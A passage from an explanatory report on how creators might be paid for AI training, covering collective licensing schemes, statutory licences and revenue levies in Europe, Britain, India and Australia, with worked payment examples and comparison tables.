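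*Compensation Design*, a 2026 Google Research paper by Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, analyses these payment rules in general. Under Shapley payments there may be no stable outcome, because somebody always gains by joining or leaving, whereas payment by added value always has a stable outcome. If each contributor's costs are also small compared with the budget, every stable outcome under added-value payment achieves at least about half the best value the budget could buy. This guarantee requires diminishing returns. With code and mathematics, which each add 40 to a total of 60, the rule would promise more money than the fund has.

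Vincent and Hecht suggest measuring the value of large groups instead of individuals. Measuring the value of two groups takes only four training runs, and the payments depend less on technical choices. Each group's members can then decide how to divide the money, as musicians and authors already do through collecting societies.

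## Voluntary and extended collective licences

Collecting societies, formally called *collective management organisations*, license many rightsholders' works together, collect the fees and divide the money. They date from the nineteenth century, when composers could not visit every hall that played their music to ask for payment. Several now sell licences for AI, but no developer of a leading model is publicly known to have bought one for training.

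### From a signature to a payment

Suppose the illustrator who drew the heron joins a society for pictures.

1. The illustrator signs a *mandate*, a contract that lets the society license certain uses of the drawings.
2. The society adds the drawings to its list of works and records who owns each one.
3. It sets a *tariff*, which may be a flat fee, a price per copy or a share of the customer's revenue. A customer who pays gets a *blanket licence* for every work on the list.
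4. Customers report which works they used. If they can't, the society has to estimate.
5. The society deducts its running costs and sometimes a contribution to social or cultural causes.
6. It divides the rest among its members according to its distribution rules.

Collecting societies' deductions vary. GEMA (2026), the German music society, reported earnings of €1.34 billion for 2025 and could distribute €1.15 billion after costs of 14.1%. GEMA's *Information about distribution in the categories GOP, GOP VR* (2026) lists a 9% commission on two categories of income that it divides using usage reports, plus 1% for social and cultural purposes in one of them. Paul Melcher, a consultant to the picture industry, writes in Kaptur that European societies commonly take 15–30%.

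Members accept these deductions because dealing with customers one by one would cost more. Take a million illustrators, each with one drawing that is worth €5 to a developer and that the illustrator would license for €2. A million deals would create a gain of €3 million, but if each negotiation costs €20, reaching them would cost €20 million. The other costs in this table are also invented:

| | Separate deals | Society's first developer | Society's second developer |
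|---|---|---|---|
| Signing up illustrators, €1 each | – | €1 million | – |
| Negotiating | €20 million | €0.1 million | €0.1 million |
| Handling reports and payments, €0.50 each | – | €0.5 million | €0.5 million |
| Total cost | €20 million | €1.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Gain left after costs | Minus €17 million | €1.4 million | €2.4 million |

If each developer pays €4 million for the licence, each illustrator receives €2.40 from the first developer's payment and €3.40 from the second's. The saving grows as more developers buy licences. A million owners and ten developers would need ten million separate contracts without a collecting society, but only a million mandates and ten licences with one.

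The sum depends on how much a developer will pay for each work. If the first developer would pay only €1 a drawing, its fee would not cover the society's costs.

### Covering people who never joined

A *voluntary collective licence* covers only members of the collecting society that grants it. Under an *extended collective licence*, once a substantial number of rightsholders of one kind have joined the society, the law applies its licence to everyone else of that kind unless they opt out. The Nordic countries introduced extended licences in the early 1960s so that broadcasters would not have to trace every author.

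Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states use extended licences where asking each rightsholder for permission would be "onerous and impractical". The collecting society must be "sufficiently representative" of the owners of that type of work and of the rights it licenses, though the directive sets no percentage. The society must treat members and non-members equally, and rightsholders must be able to opt out easily at any time.

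Suppose a country has 100,000 professional photographers, of whom 60,000 belong to a collecting society. A voluntary licence covers only those members, while an extended one covers all 100,000 except those who opt out. But if nearly all the members are press photographers, the society may be representative for news pictures but not for wedding albums.

AI training seems to fit Article 12 well, and Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), a two-part legal analysis, considers extended licensing potentially the most balanced of the collective models. A survey by the Council of the EU found that collecting societies prefer it too. However, national law cannot override the EU's exception for text and data mining, so a national extended licence would cover only people who had already opted out of mining. They would have to opt out again to stay out of the licence. The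 illustrator would not be paid without opting out of mining, because developers could otherwise use the heron illustration for free.

Wolters Kluwer lists further problems. A national licence is valid in only one country, while training usually involves works from many. If the licence permits copying for training but not the display of copied passages in a chatbot's answers, the developer can still face claims over those answers. A developer with direct licences might also pay twice for the same works.

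Spain was the first to try to introduce extended licences for AI. Its government published a draft decree in November 2024 but withdrew it two months later after strong opposition from authors' organisations. The draft gave developers ten working days to "cease using" a work once its owner opted out, but did not explain how to do that with a model already on sale, which may need retraining to remove one work's influence. The US Copyright Office acknowledged in May 2025 that extended licensing might help, but recommended letting the voluntary market develop first, as Melcher reports.

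### Licences for text

Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has developed a voluntary AI licence with two member bodies, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). The agency's Serena Dederding told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to involve larger developers and larger publishers, and that many other rightsholders cannot yet reach the market.

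CLA planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers could only begin opting in around 10 March 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). Publishers choose material for an online store, and developers pay to use that material for training and retrieval. The law firm Wiggin explains that the scheme is voluntary and operates alongside publishers' direct deals. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* offers developers an indemnity against third-party infringement claims but gives no price.

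In March the agency was in "early discussions" with AI companies. PLS's conference report, *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026), still described collective licensing as "a possible route", although speakers at the conference counted $3.2 billion in known revenue from AI data licences since 2023. No developer is publicly known to have signed the UK training licence.

The agency has had less difficulty with employers. Since 1 May 2025, its business licence has let staff copy participating publishers' works into prompts for AI tools that do not train on those prompts (Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*). In July 2026, PLS asked publishers whether to extend these permissions to schools and universities, and whether to include publishers by default (ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026)).

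The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American licensing body, has also added AI rights to its annual business licences. They let a company use works internally, for instance to summarise journal articles. PPC Land's *CCC launches four AI licensing options including pay-per-use for universities* describes how the range has since grown. These licences earn money from customers who already pay for copying, but no developer of a leading model is publicly known to have trained one under a CCC licence.

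Nordic collecting societies also license AI uses. *Licensing works for AI*, by Still (2026), a senior adviser at a Finnish ministry, asks whether some of these licences comply with EU law, because they cover uses that a copyright exception already allows. A company that buys permission for such a use pays for something it could do for free. According to the paper, developers clearly do need permission to include protected works in an AI system's output.

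The largest voluntary scheme for websites began as the RSL Collective. It offered AI companies a single contract in place of "100,000 separate content deals", while leaving publishers free to make their own deals, as WAN-IFRA's *RSL’s AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) reports. In November 2026 it became the Internet Licensing Collective, with more than 3,000 media brands, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*. Its first customer, Yahoo, pays a blanket fee tied to revenue for its AI search engine Scout, and publishers earn according to how Scout uses their material. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Guaglione (2026) reports that the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not disclose the amount.

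Guaglione also reports an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licences could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate rests partly on scaling laws, and no AI company is known to pay close to that share through a collective.

### Licences for music

STIM, the Swedish music society, launched its AI licence in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs (CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*). STIM limited the repertoire and called the launch a test in "a controlled setting" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden’s STIM has launched the world’s first AI license*).

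Rightsholders receive a fee for training and a share of later revenue, at rates that STIM has not published. STIM divides the training money equally among all licensed works. It divides the money from generated songs according to which works influenced each song, or according to the training data where that method proves unreliable. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to measure this influence through an approved attribution provider and send the results to STIM. Using a generated song in a film, a television programme or a large advertising campaign requires a separate agreement.

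The approved software has to run while the model trains. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* points out that the licence therefore cannot help musicians collect from Suno and Udio, two music generators whose developers trained them without that software. Paying the same amount for every work also means that a hundred short jingles earn more than one symphony.

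GEMA publicly asks for much more. Its *Two components* sets the tariff at 30% of a provider's net income from a generative AI system, with a minimum royalty for systems that earn little or nothing. No generative AI company is publicly known to have accepted this tariff, and GEMA has sued OpenAI and Suno.

In July 2026 GEMA also launched a dataset for tools that help musicians without producing output that competes with the works in it. The dataset supplies the recordings, information about them and all the rights together. According to GEMA, the German company Klangio began using it immediately, with around 178,000 sound files.

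| Scheme | What the customer may do | Price | Publicly known customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLA, PLS and ALCS | Train on text and retrieve it | Not published | None |
| CCC business licences | Use text with AI inside the company | Part of an annual licence | Businesses, but no leading developer for training |
| STIM | Train on music and sell generated songs | Fee and revenue share, rates not published | Songfox |
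| GEMA generative licence | Train on music and sell generated songs | 30% of net income, with a minimum | None |
| GEMA dataset | Train music tools that do not compete with the works | Not published | Klangio |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Use web content in AI search | Tied to revenue, amount not published | Yahoo |

Three of the named customers are buying something they could not easily take. Yahoo needs fresh pages every day, Klangio gets organised files, and Songfox sells its customers songs that are legal to use. A developer that already has copies of the works would get only permission to use them.

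### Whether permission is worth buying

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, make the fullest case for voluntary licences. Gervais is a law professor and Finlay a copyright lawyer, and CCC, which published the paper, sells such licences. They argue that large owners with famous catalogues should keep negotiating directly, while collecting societies handle the many uses too small to negotiate individually. They add that court rulings apply only within one country and may conflict for years, so a licence that works in many countries gives developers certainty that no single court can provide.

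The value of that certainty depends on what developers expect the courts to decide. A developer that already has the works will pay no more for a licence than the damages it expects to face without one, so a ruling that doubles its chance of losing also doubles the most it will pay.

A developer that expects to win in court has little reason to pay for the legal certainty of a licence, and recent rulings point in different directions. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing and reproducing song lyrics. But according to Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (2026), Britain's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* treated an image model as not being an infringing copy, and India's *ANI Media v. OpenAI* treated training as fair dealing, a narrower exception than fair use.

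A licence is less useful to a developer when the society's catalogue has gaps. The first part of the Wolters Kluwer piece argues that small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join a voluntary scheme, so the catalogue stays incomplete and creators outside it can still sue the developer. Societies also have weak bargaining power, because a developer can license directly from the largest rights holders. Gaps matter less if the developer trains only on files that the society supplies, as with the UK's online store, because even a small, clean collection can be useful. A licence for a past crawl of the web, by contrast, needs to cover nearly everyone whose work is in it.

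PLS's chief executive, Tom West, expects developers to accept licensing eventually. He told Tobitt that publishers are blocking more crawlers, that lawsuits are multiplying, and that AI companies know they need human work. The blocking seems the strongest reason, since it affects material that developers don't have yet. The need for human work may not persuade any one company to pay, even if the industry as a whole has that need, because the company would bear the whole cost of supporting new work that also benefits its rivals.

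### Pictures and very small payments

Collective licensing for AI training is less developed for photographers and illustrators than for authors. Melcher notes that DACS and PICSEL, two British bodies for visual artists, had no AI training licence in March 2026. Licensing began with text because publishers already had catalogues with clear ownership, while online pictures often lack reliable records of who made them.

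Even if developers handed over complete lists of the pictures they used, a society would have to match billions of files to their owners. For older models, such lists may never have existed. Without them, the society would have to divide the money by estimated market share, which favours people who already sell a lot.

Melcher describes a standard called ISCC, which calculates a code from the picture, so a resized copy gets a code similar to the original's. An illustrator could generate codes for a whole portfolio today and compare them with a developer's list later, but only if the developer publishes one.

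Melcher also thinks the payments would be too small to send. He imagines a photographer with 50,000 pictures in a training set and predicts a payment of fractions of a cent. That is plausible as a payment per picture, but too low for the photographer's total. If a $10 million fund covers 5 billion pictures, each earns a fifth of a cent and the photographer gets $100 before deductions. An illustrator with 40 drawings in the set would get 8 cents. If the society paid out only balances of $10 or more, a member would need 5,000 pictures to receive anything.

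Private brokers pay more, but mostly for bulk collections, so an illustrator with 40 drawings has little to offer them. Troveo, which licenses video to AI companies, had paid owners over $5 million by late 2025. It has some 2,400 licensors, so the average is roughly $2,000 each.

### The European Parliament and the societies

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI, with 460 votes in favour. Its committee text, *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asks the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators and small firms. The EU's Intellectual Property Office would support the process. Rightsholders could still refuse or set their own price, and the text opposes a global training licence for a flat fee.

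For the press, the text goes slightly further, suggesting that the law could presume a collective body manages publishers' and journalists' AI rights unless they prefer to license individually. In practice, this might work much like an extended licence.

The resolution does not bind the Commission, and some of the societies it is meant to help think voluntary licensing is not enough. GESAC (2026), which represents 32 European authors' societies, told the Commission in June that major AI services still refuse to cooperate. It wrote that the few existing licences mostly involve large rightsholders and resulted from American lawsuits. GESAC has an interest in stronger rules because its members would earn commission on new licences, but its complaint is consistent with the short list of customers above.

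GESAC supports collective licensing, including extended licences for research, but wants legislation to make developers negotiate. GESAC and the Parliament favour a *rebuttable presumption of use*. If a developer did not disclose what it used, a court would assume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. GESAC would also apply the presumption to developers that refuse to cooperate with societies.

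The Parliament wants the Intellectual Property Office to manage a list of opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer hopes such a registry could grow into a licensing hub, with automated contracts and usage records modelled on online advertising, but GESAC warns that a central registry would add complexity and delay while infringement continues.

The presumption would help most where works leave no trace in a model's output. A songwriter could sue without first proving what was in a secret dataset. Even then, the developer could still rely on the data-mining exception if the songwriter had not opted out.

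## Statutory licences and levies on AI revenue

A collecting society can only offer a licence, and a developer that already has the works can ignore the offer. Legislators can make payment compulsory through a statutory licence or a levy.

Under a *statutory licence*, the law permits a use in return for payment, and the rightsholder cannot refuse. Australian schools, for example, may copy books and pictures without asking permission. They pay "equitable remuneration" to a collecting society, and the Copyright Tribunal sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree (Milicevic and Giles, *Copyright and AI*, 2025).

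A *levy* is a compulsory charge on a product or on revenue. The money goes into a fund, and nobody has to establish whose works the payer used. A levy doesn't itself give permission to use works, but most proposed AI levies come with permission to train, so people often confuse them with licences.

A statutory licence for training would owe money to an illustrator whose work was used to train a model, but not to a colleague who has never put a drawing online. A levy could pay both of them, or neither if the fund's managers chose to spend the money on something else, such as a film school.

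Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide what triggers the payment, what base the rate applies to, how high the rate is, who receives the money, and which right the creator loses.

### Private copying as the precedent

In the early 1960s, many West Germans taped music at home, which infringed copyright. The music society GEMA wanted shops to check the identity of everyone who bought a tape recorder. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this in 1964, partly because enforcement would have meant looking into people's homes. A 1965 law let people continue taping and made manufacturers pay rightsholders up to 5% of what they earned from each recorder.

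EU law has let member states permit private copying since 2001, provided that rightsholders receive "fair compensation". A typical scheme works like this:

1. The law lets people copy music, films or texts for private use.
2. The manufacturer or importer of a phone or hard disk pays a fixed sum per device, and usually adds it to the price.
3. Collecting societies receive the money and use surveys to estimate what people copy.
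4. They pay rightsholders according to those estimates. In some countries they set part of the money aside for cultural projects or for artists in need.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Padawan* (2010) that compensation for private copying must reflect the harm it does. The societies need not prove that a particular buyer copied anything, but countries may not charge the levy on devices that businesses buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. In 2013 the Court accepted that half of the money could go to social and cultural institutions, as long as these benefit the rightsholders and don't discriminate.

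Madera (2025) proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers pay a fee and authorised organisations distribute it. In both cases, there are too many recipients for separate contracts. But West Germany needed a levy because nobody could monitor millions of tape recorders, whereas there are few leading AI developers, and a law could make them keep records. The harm from AI is also harder to estimate. A taped record may replace a sale of that record, but an illustrator can lose work to an AI model that never copied her drawings.

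### Mistral's levy

The best-known levy proposal comes from Mistral, a French AI developer that would have to pay the levy itself. In a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, complained that the EU's opt-out satisfies no one. He wrote that protected works keep spreading online whatever their owners do, while developers in the United States and China train under permissive rules or none.

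In its policy paper, Mistral AI proposes a revenue-based levy on every commercial provider that places a model on the European market or puts one into service there, including foreign providers. The money would go to a central European fund for new creative work and for Europe's cultural sectors. In return, providers would not be liable for training on material accessible on the web.

Press reports give different figures for the rate. ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* notes that Mensch's article gives no percentage, and neither does the policy paper. The figure with the clearest source is 1–1.5% of revenue, which Mistral's head of external affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, gave to AFP, according to a story carried by Black Belt News Network. Electron Libre's *Mistral proposes a fund for culture* reports 3–5%. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate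 in Europe* mentions a report of 1–5% and says Mistral did not confirm it.

The fund would support culture without paying anyone for a particular work, which ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* identifies as a problem for most creators. Our illustrator would presumably have to apply for a grant. The fund fits the commons argument, and the incentive argument if the grants lead to good new work, but it would do little to satisfy someone who thinks developers owe owners for what they took.

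The protection from liability could be worth much more to developers than the levy would cost them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit by authors. A month before the article appeared, the French news site Mediapart accused Mistral of training on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs but cannot completely exclude popular works because so many copies are online. A pirated copy of a novel is also "accessible on the web", and Mistral does not say in its text whether the protection would cover it.

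Sacem, the French music society, welcomed the idea cautiously, according to Electron Libre, while producers called for voluntary licences.

### Senftleben and Drexl: charging for competition

Two legal scholars would base the charge on AI's effect on the market for human work. Martin Senftleben would exempt training from copyright and instead charge companies that offer or use AI systems capable of replacing human work. If a newspaper published articles by a chatbot, for example, both the chatbot's provider and the newspaper might have to pay. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds for human writers.

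Senftleben's reason for moving the charge is that the EU's present rules burden developers without ensuring that authors get paid. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* judges those rules by whether they lead to payments to individual authors as well as deals between companies. A publisher that has opted out can sell a licence and keep the fee, so an opt-out doesn't guarantee that the author is paid.

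Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, proposes a flat-rate levy on both providers and operators of AI services. heise online's *AI companies should pay a levy to the press and creatives* summarises his argument:

1. AI displaces human work from the market without necessarily copying it.
2. Copyright law covers only copying, so it cannot deal with this harm alone.
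3. Creators whose works no developer used face the same competition as everyone else.
4. All of them should therefore share the money, and nobody needs to prove what was in a training set.

Drexl adds that developers should accept the levy because models that run short of human work will make more errors and may collapse. This is the weakest part of the case, since researchers disagree about how serious the danger of collapse is. The argument from competition does not depend on that danger, but it implies that a developer that licensed every work it used would owe as much as one that licensed nothing, because both products compete with creators equally. The fund's managers would also have to decide how much competition each group of creators faces, since a translator, for example, has probably lost more work to AI than a sculptor has.

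Drexl suggests a second charge to fund journalism, which citizens would pay the way German households pay for public broadcasting. Voters would decide each year which press publishers receive the money. Publishers would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of their costs on paying journalists, which would discourage them from taking the money and replacing their journalists with a chatbot.

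### Open Future's mechanism

Open Future, a European think tank that works on open knowledge, published the most detailed plan on 10 November 2026, as a response to a European Commission consultation. The Commission wants creators to earn more and developers to get easier access to works. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that these aims conflict as long as each owner negotiates separately, because stricter opt-outs make data harder to get and broader exceptions leave owners unpaid. It proposes the following:

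- **Trigger:** A company pays when it commercially supplies access, on the EU market, to a model trained on publicly available content. It doesn't matter where the company is based or where it trained the model.
- **Base and rate:** The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying model access into a single EU fund. Open Future does not propose a figure.
- **Right lost:** Owners can no longer opt publicly available content out of training.
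- **Right gained:** Creators and rightsholders get a legal claim to payment that they cannot waive, and only collecting societies can exercise it.
- **Recipients:** The larger part goes through collecting societies to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A significant fixed share goes to the stewards of public content, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

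The plan exempts research and the release of open-source models until someone sells access to the model. It excludes material behind a paywall, so the owners can still choose whether to license it. It also doesn't cover retrieval, so a publisher could still charge a chatbot's operator for fetching today's news.

The novelist keeps an unwaivable claim, like Belgium's for streaming, whatever contract they sign with a publisher. Compulsory collective management also prevents a developer from offering the novelist €50 to give up the claim. How much the novelist gets depends instead on the size of the guaranteed share for authors, which Open Future does not specify.

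The stewards' share brings in people whom copyright schemes usually miss. The Wikipedia editor would see money go to Wikipedia, and a library that digitised the dead author's books could also receive some. It is less clear where the forum user fits, because they wrote a text but almost certainly don't belong to a collecting society. The share follows from an earlier paper by Open Future's Paul Keller, *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025). Keller was concerned less with individual creators than with maintaining the supply of public knowledge, and with how few companies control access to it.

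Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, though it says the proposal is its own. Both companies would gain if individual opt-outs ended.

The Dutch language model GPT-NL shows why the revenue base matters. Its developers sought permission for its training data, and participating rightsholders are promised half of its licence revenue. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls this "levy-shaped", because deployment revenue goes into a pool that is divided according to a usage formula. But it doubts that the model can compete, and if it can't, the share would be "50% of next to nothing". If GPT-NL earned €1 million in licence revenue, rightsholders would get €500,000. A 1.5% levy on an industry with €10 billion in revenue would raise €150 million, 300 times as much.

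### Statutory licences for training

The law professors Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia would replace the EU's exception for commercial data mining with a statutory licence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining*. Developers could train on everything but would have to pay authors. *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes* (Geiger, 2025) defends the idea on human-rights grounds. Human-rights law protects both an author's material interest in a work and everyone's freedom to take part in culture and science. A right to payment serves the author's interest without letting anyone block the research.

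Paying authors instead of asking their permission is an old approach in Europe, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Limitation-based remuneration rights* (2025) argues that authors often earn more from it than from exploiting or assigning their rights. This is plausible for authors who sign everything away for a small advance, but much less so for a bestselling novelist who can negotiate. CEPA's *EU copyright needs reform to spur fair AI* suggests tying the payment to the actual or potential value of the works, letting an independent authority adjust it as the market changes, and redistributing some of the money to niche creators. It warns that a badly monitored payment could keep AI start-ups out of the market.

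India's government came close to such a system in December 2025, when its industry department published a working paper that proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Owners could not withhold their works, developers would pay a share of revenue once they sold a model, and a government committee would set the rate. Registered rightsholders would receive the money through collecting societies. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* supports collecting from revenue but criticises the proposal for giving nothing to projects such as Wikipedia. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international alliance of rightsholders' groups that opposes the licence, wrote in November that India had not moved forward with the proposal, after opposition from the US government, the creative industries and the technology industry.

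*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) proposes that Britain combine a compulsory licence with a levy. A developer of a large model could either agree terms with rightsholders or pay the levy, which has one charge for each major round of training and another for heavy commercial use of the finished model. In the paper's example, a company pays when it first trains a music generator, pays again six months later when it trains the model further on recent British releases, and keeps paying as subscribers generate songs. A company could pay little under a training charge alone by training rarely and selling a lot, or under a sales charge alone by giving the model away and earning its money from advertising. The drawback of having both charges is that someone must measure both training and commercial use.

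An independent trust would negotiate the rates and distribute the money, and its trustees would have a legal duty to creators. A separate body would audit what the developers disclose.

### Australia changes course

The Australian government ruled out an exception for data mining in October 2025 and began looking at licences instead. Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* describes the consultation paper that followed, which set out three licensing options. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (quoted in AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026).

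Two months later, an independent senator tabled confidential government proposals that seemed to point the other way. According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), the government was considering two options:

- **A deal threshold:** A developer that has made financial deals with enough rights companies may train on all other unprotected Australian material.
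- **A collective agreement:** Developers sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which can also grant access to the work of non-members in the same industry.

Under either option, creators would have to "digitally protect" their work to opt out. Because they can opt out, neither option is a pure statutory licence. The collective agreement is a form of extended collective licence. The deal threshold is more unusual and worse for small creators. If the threshold were twenty deals, a developer would naturally make them with the twenty companies that offered the most for the money. The developer would no longer have to ask an illustrator for permission, and the illustrator might get nothing in return.

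Rightsholders responded with a series of letters. In October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected that the options were effectively a data-mining exception. They also opposed a reported alternative in which developers would pay into a pool in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

An Australian parliamentary committee on AI published its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists copyright payments among the main ones. The committee backed finding a new way to compensate artists, and the governing Labor party won the opposition's support for a copyright change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The music industry still opposes changing the law. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA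 AMCOS, the country's main music society, welcomed only the finding that creators must keep control.

Australia had not settled on a scheme by early December. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) notes that a large law firm is also testing interest in a class action, but thinks neither development yet resolves who gets paid and who gets asked.

### The five choices compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Base | Rate | Recipients | Right lost |
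|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-copying levy | Sale of a device | Devices sold | A sum per device | Rightsholders, sometimes cultural funds | To forbid private copies |
| Mistral AI | Offering a model commercially in Europe | Revenue | 1–1.5%, according to an executive | A fund for new work and culture | To sue over training on web material |
| Senftleben | Offering or using AI that can replace human work | Left open | Left open | Social and cultural funds | To forbid training |
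| Drexl | Providing or operating an AI service | Left open | A flat rate, no figure | Creators, whether or not AI used their work | None stated |
| Open Future | Selling model access in the EU | EU revenue from model access | Left open | Creators, rightsholders and stewards | To opt public content out of training |
| Geiger | Commercial training | Left open | Left open | Authors | To opt out |
| Javanshir and colleagues | Major training rounds and heavy use | Scale of training; output or revenue | The trust negotiates it | Rightsholders and the creative sector | To refuse training |
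| India | Selling a trained model | Revenue | A government committee sets it | Registered rightsholders | To refuse training |
| Australia, deal threshold | Training in Australia | Private deals | By negotiation | Companies with deals | To be asked first |
| Australia, collective agreement | Training in Australia | Collective deals | By negotiation | Members and non-members of societies | To be asked first |

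The rate column has the fewest entries. Only Mistral, which would itself have to pay an AI levy, has proposed a rate for one.

### What a levy might pay

Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year from selling model access in the EU. A levy of 1.5% would raise €150 million. If two-thirds of that went to creators and the rest to libraries, other stewards and running costs, a million creators would share €100 million, or €100 each.

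The payment changes with the rate and the number of people who can claim:

| Rate | Creators' share | 100,000 claimants | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €67 million | €667 | €67 | €6.70 |
| 1.5% | €100 million | €1,000 | €100 | €10 |
| 5% | €333 million | €3,333 | €333 | €33 |
| 15% | €1 billion | €10,000 | €1,000 | €100 |

The definition of a creator can affect payments more than the rate does, though lawmakers tend to argue about the rate. A country might have 100,000 people who earn their living mainly from writing, music or pictures, and ten million who have posted something original online. Using the broader definition would cut each payment by 99%, and none of the rates in the table is high enough to offset that.

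Payment costs also limit how many people a fund can reach. At a rate of 1.5%, the €100 million raised would give ten million claimants €10 each, and if it cost €5 to identify and pay each claimant, half of the money would be lost. Split among all 450 million EU residents, as in plans for a dividend funded by per-word fees, the €100 million would come to 22 cents each. It could instead fund 5,000 grants of €20,000, each enough to give someone time to write a book. This is a practical reason for the cultural funds that Mistral and Senftleben prefer, though most of the people whose work trained the models would receive nothing.

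The sums are modest for developers. A levy raising €150 million a year would take almost nine years to collect as much as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which is about €1.3 billion at the exchange rate implied by AFP's figures. Developers also might not bear much of the cost. End users largely pay for copyright royalties, according to an economic study for the European Parliament (2025). If a company passed on the whole charge, a €20 subscription would rise by about 30 cents.

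The same study finds that a statutory licence gives the best results under most of its assumptions. Compulsory access gives developers enough data, and a regulator can set a royalty high enough to keep new work coming without making AI too expensive. Licensing markets do worse in the study because finding owners costs too much and too many works stay unlicensed. The case for a statutory licence therefore depends on the government choosing the rate well. It also depends on the payments encouraging new work, and €100 a year is unlikely to encourage anyone to create more.

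### Losing the right to refuse

Wolters Kluwer argues that statutory licences leave authors free only to claim money, which won't satisfy people who object to the training itself. Nobody can refuse a customer under a statutory licence, whereas a collecting society that manages rights compulsorily still can.

Defenders reply that the right has little practical value today because opt-outs work poorly. Open Future would also let owners keep control by restricting access. That works for a newspaper with subscribers, but an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find customers would have to choose between being visible and being left out of training.

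*Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a survey of 1,524 Australian adults in which 78% supported keeping the requirement for permission and 9% favoured changing the law. The recording industry's trade association released the poll. The reported result concerns use without permission, so it doesn't show how many people would accept a compulsory licence that paid creators well.

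Drexl's levy avoids the objection because a legislature could adopt it without changing copyright law. But developers would pay the levy and still face lawsuits, so they would have no reason to support it.

### A low price fixed by politics

The Digital Creators Coalition predicts that creators would receive a "miniscule fraction" of their works' value under the Australian proposals. The available numbers partly support this prediction. Mistral's 1–1.5% is at most a tenth of what Mather Economics thinks publishers could get through collective licences, and it is even further below GEMA's tariff for music alone. But no leading developer has accepted a rate close to Mather's estimate or GEMA's tariff.

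Prices set by law can also go out of date. In 1909 the US Congress fixed the royalty for reproducing a song on a record or piano roll at two cents a copy. It was still two cents in 1977, although consumer prices had risen about sevenfold. A rate set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem because payments grow with the industry.

*Final-offer arbitration* is one way to take the decision away from politicians, and a text from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, recommends making it compulsory. Each side names a figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the arbitrator thinks 4% is fair, developers offer 1% and creators ask for 10%, the developers win because their figure is closer. If creators had asked for 6%, they would have won. This gives both sides a reason to make reasonable offers, but the arbitrator still needs evidence of what the works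 are worth, and developers hold most of it.

The market price is also a poor benchmark for a levy where one buyer faces many sellers, because that price is itself too low. For a drawing that the developer has already copied, it may be zero. Even a low levy could therefore leave an illustrator better off, though a large publisher has more to lose.

### What would happen to private deals

Once the law lets developers train on a newspaper's open archive, a licence to do the same thing is worth nothing to them. Under the British plan, private agreements reduce the levy, so they keep some value, but the levy limits what anyone can charge for them. If a deal with the newspaper would cut a developer's levy by €20,000, the developer won't pay much more than that, however much the archive contributes to the model.

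Mensch writes that the fund would "complement, not crowd out" direct deals. This is true of deals for things the levy does not cover, such as retrieval, paywalled articles, commissioned work and well-organised files with reliable ownership records, which developers already pay for most readily. The claim does not hold for ordinary training licences for public web pages. A scheme could let developers deduct what they have paid for licences, so that they are not charged twice for the same works.

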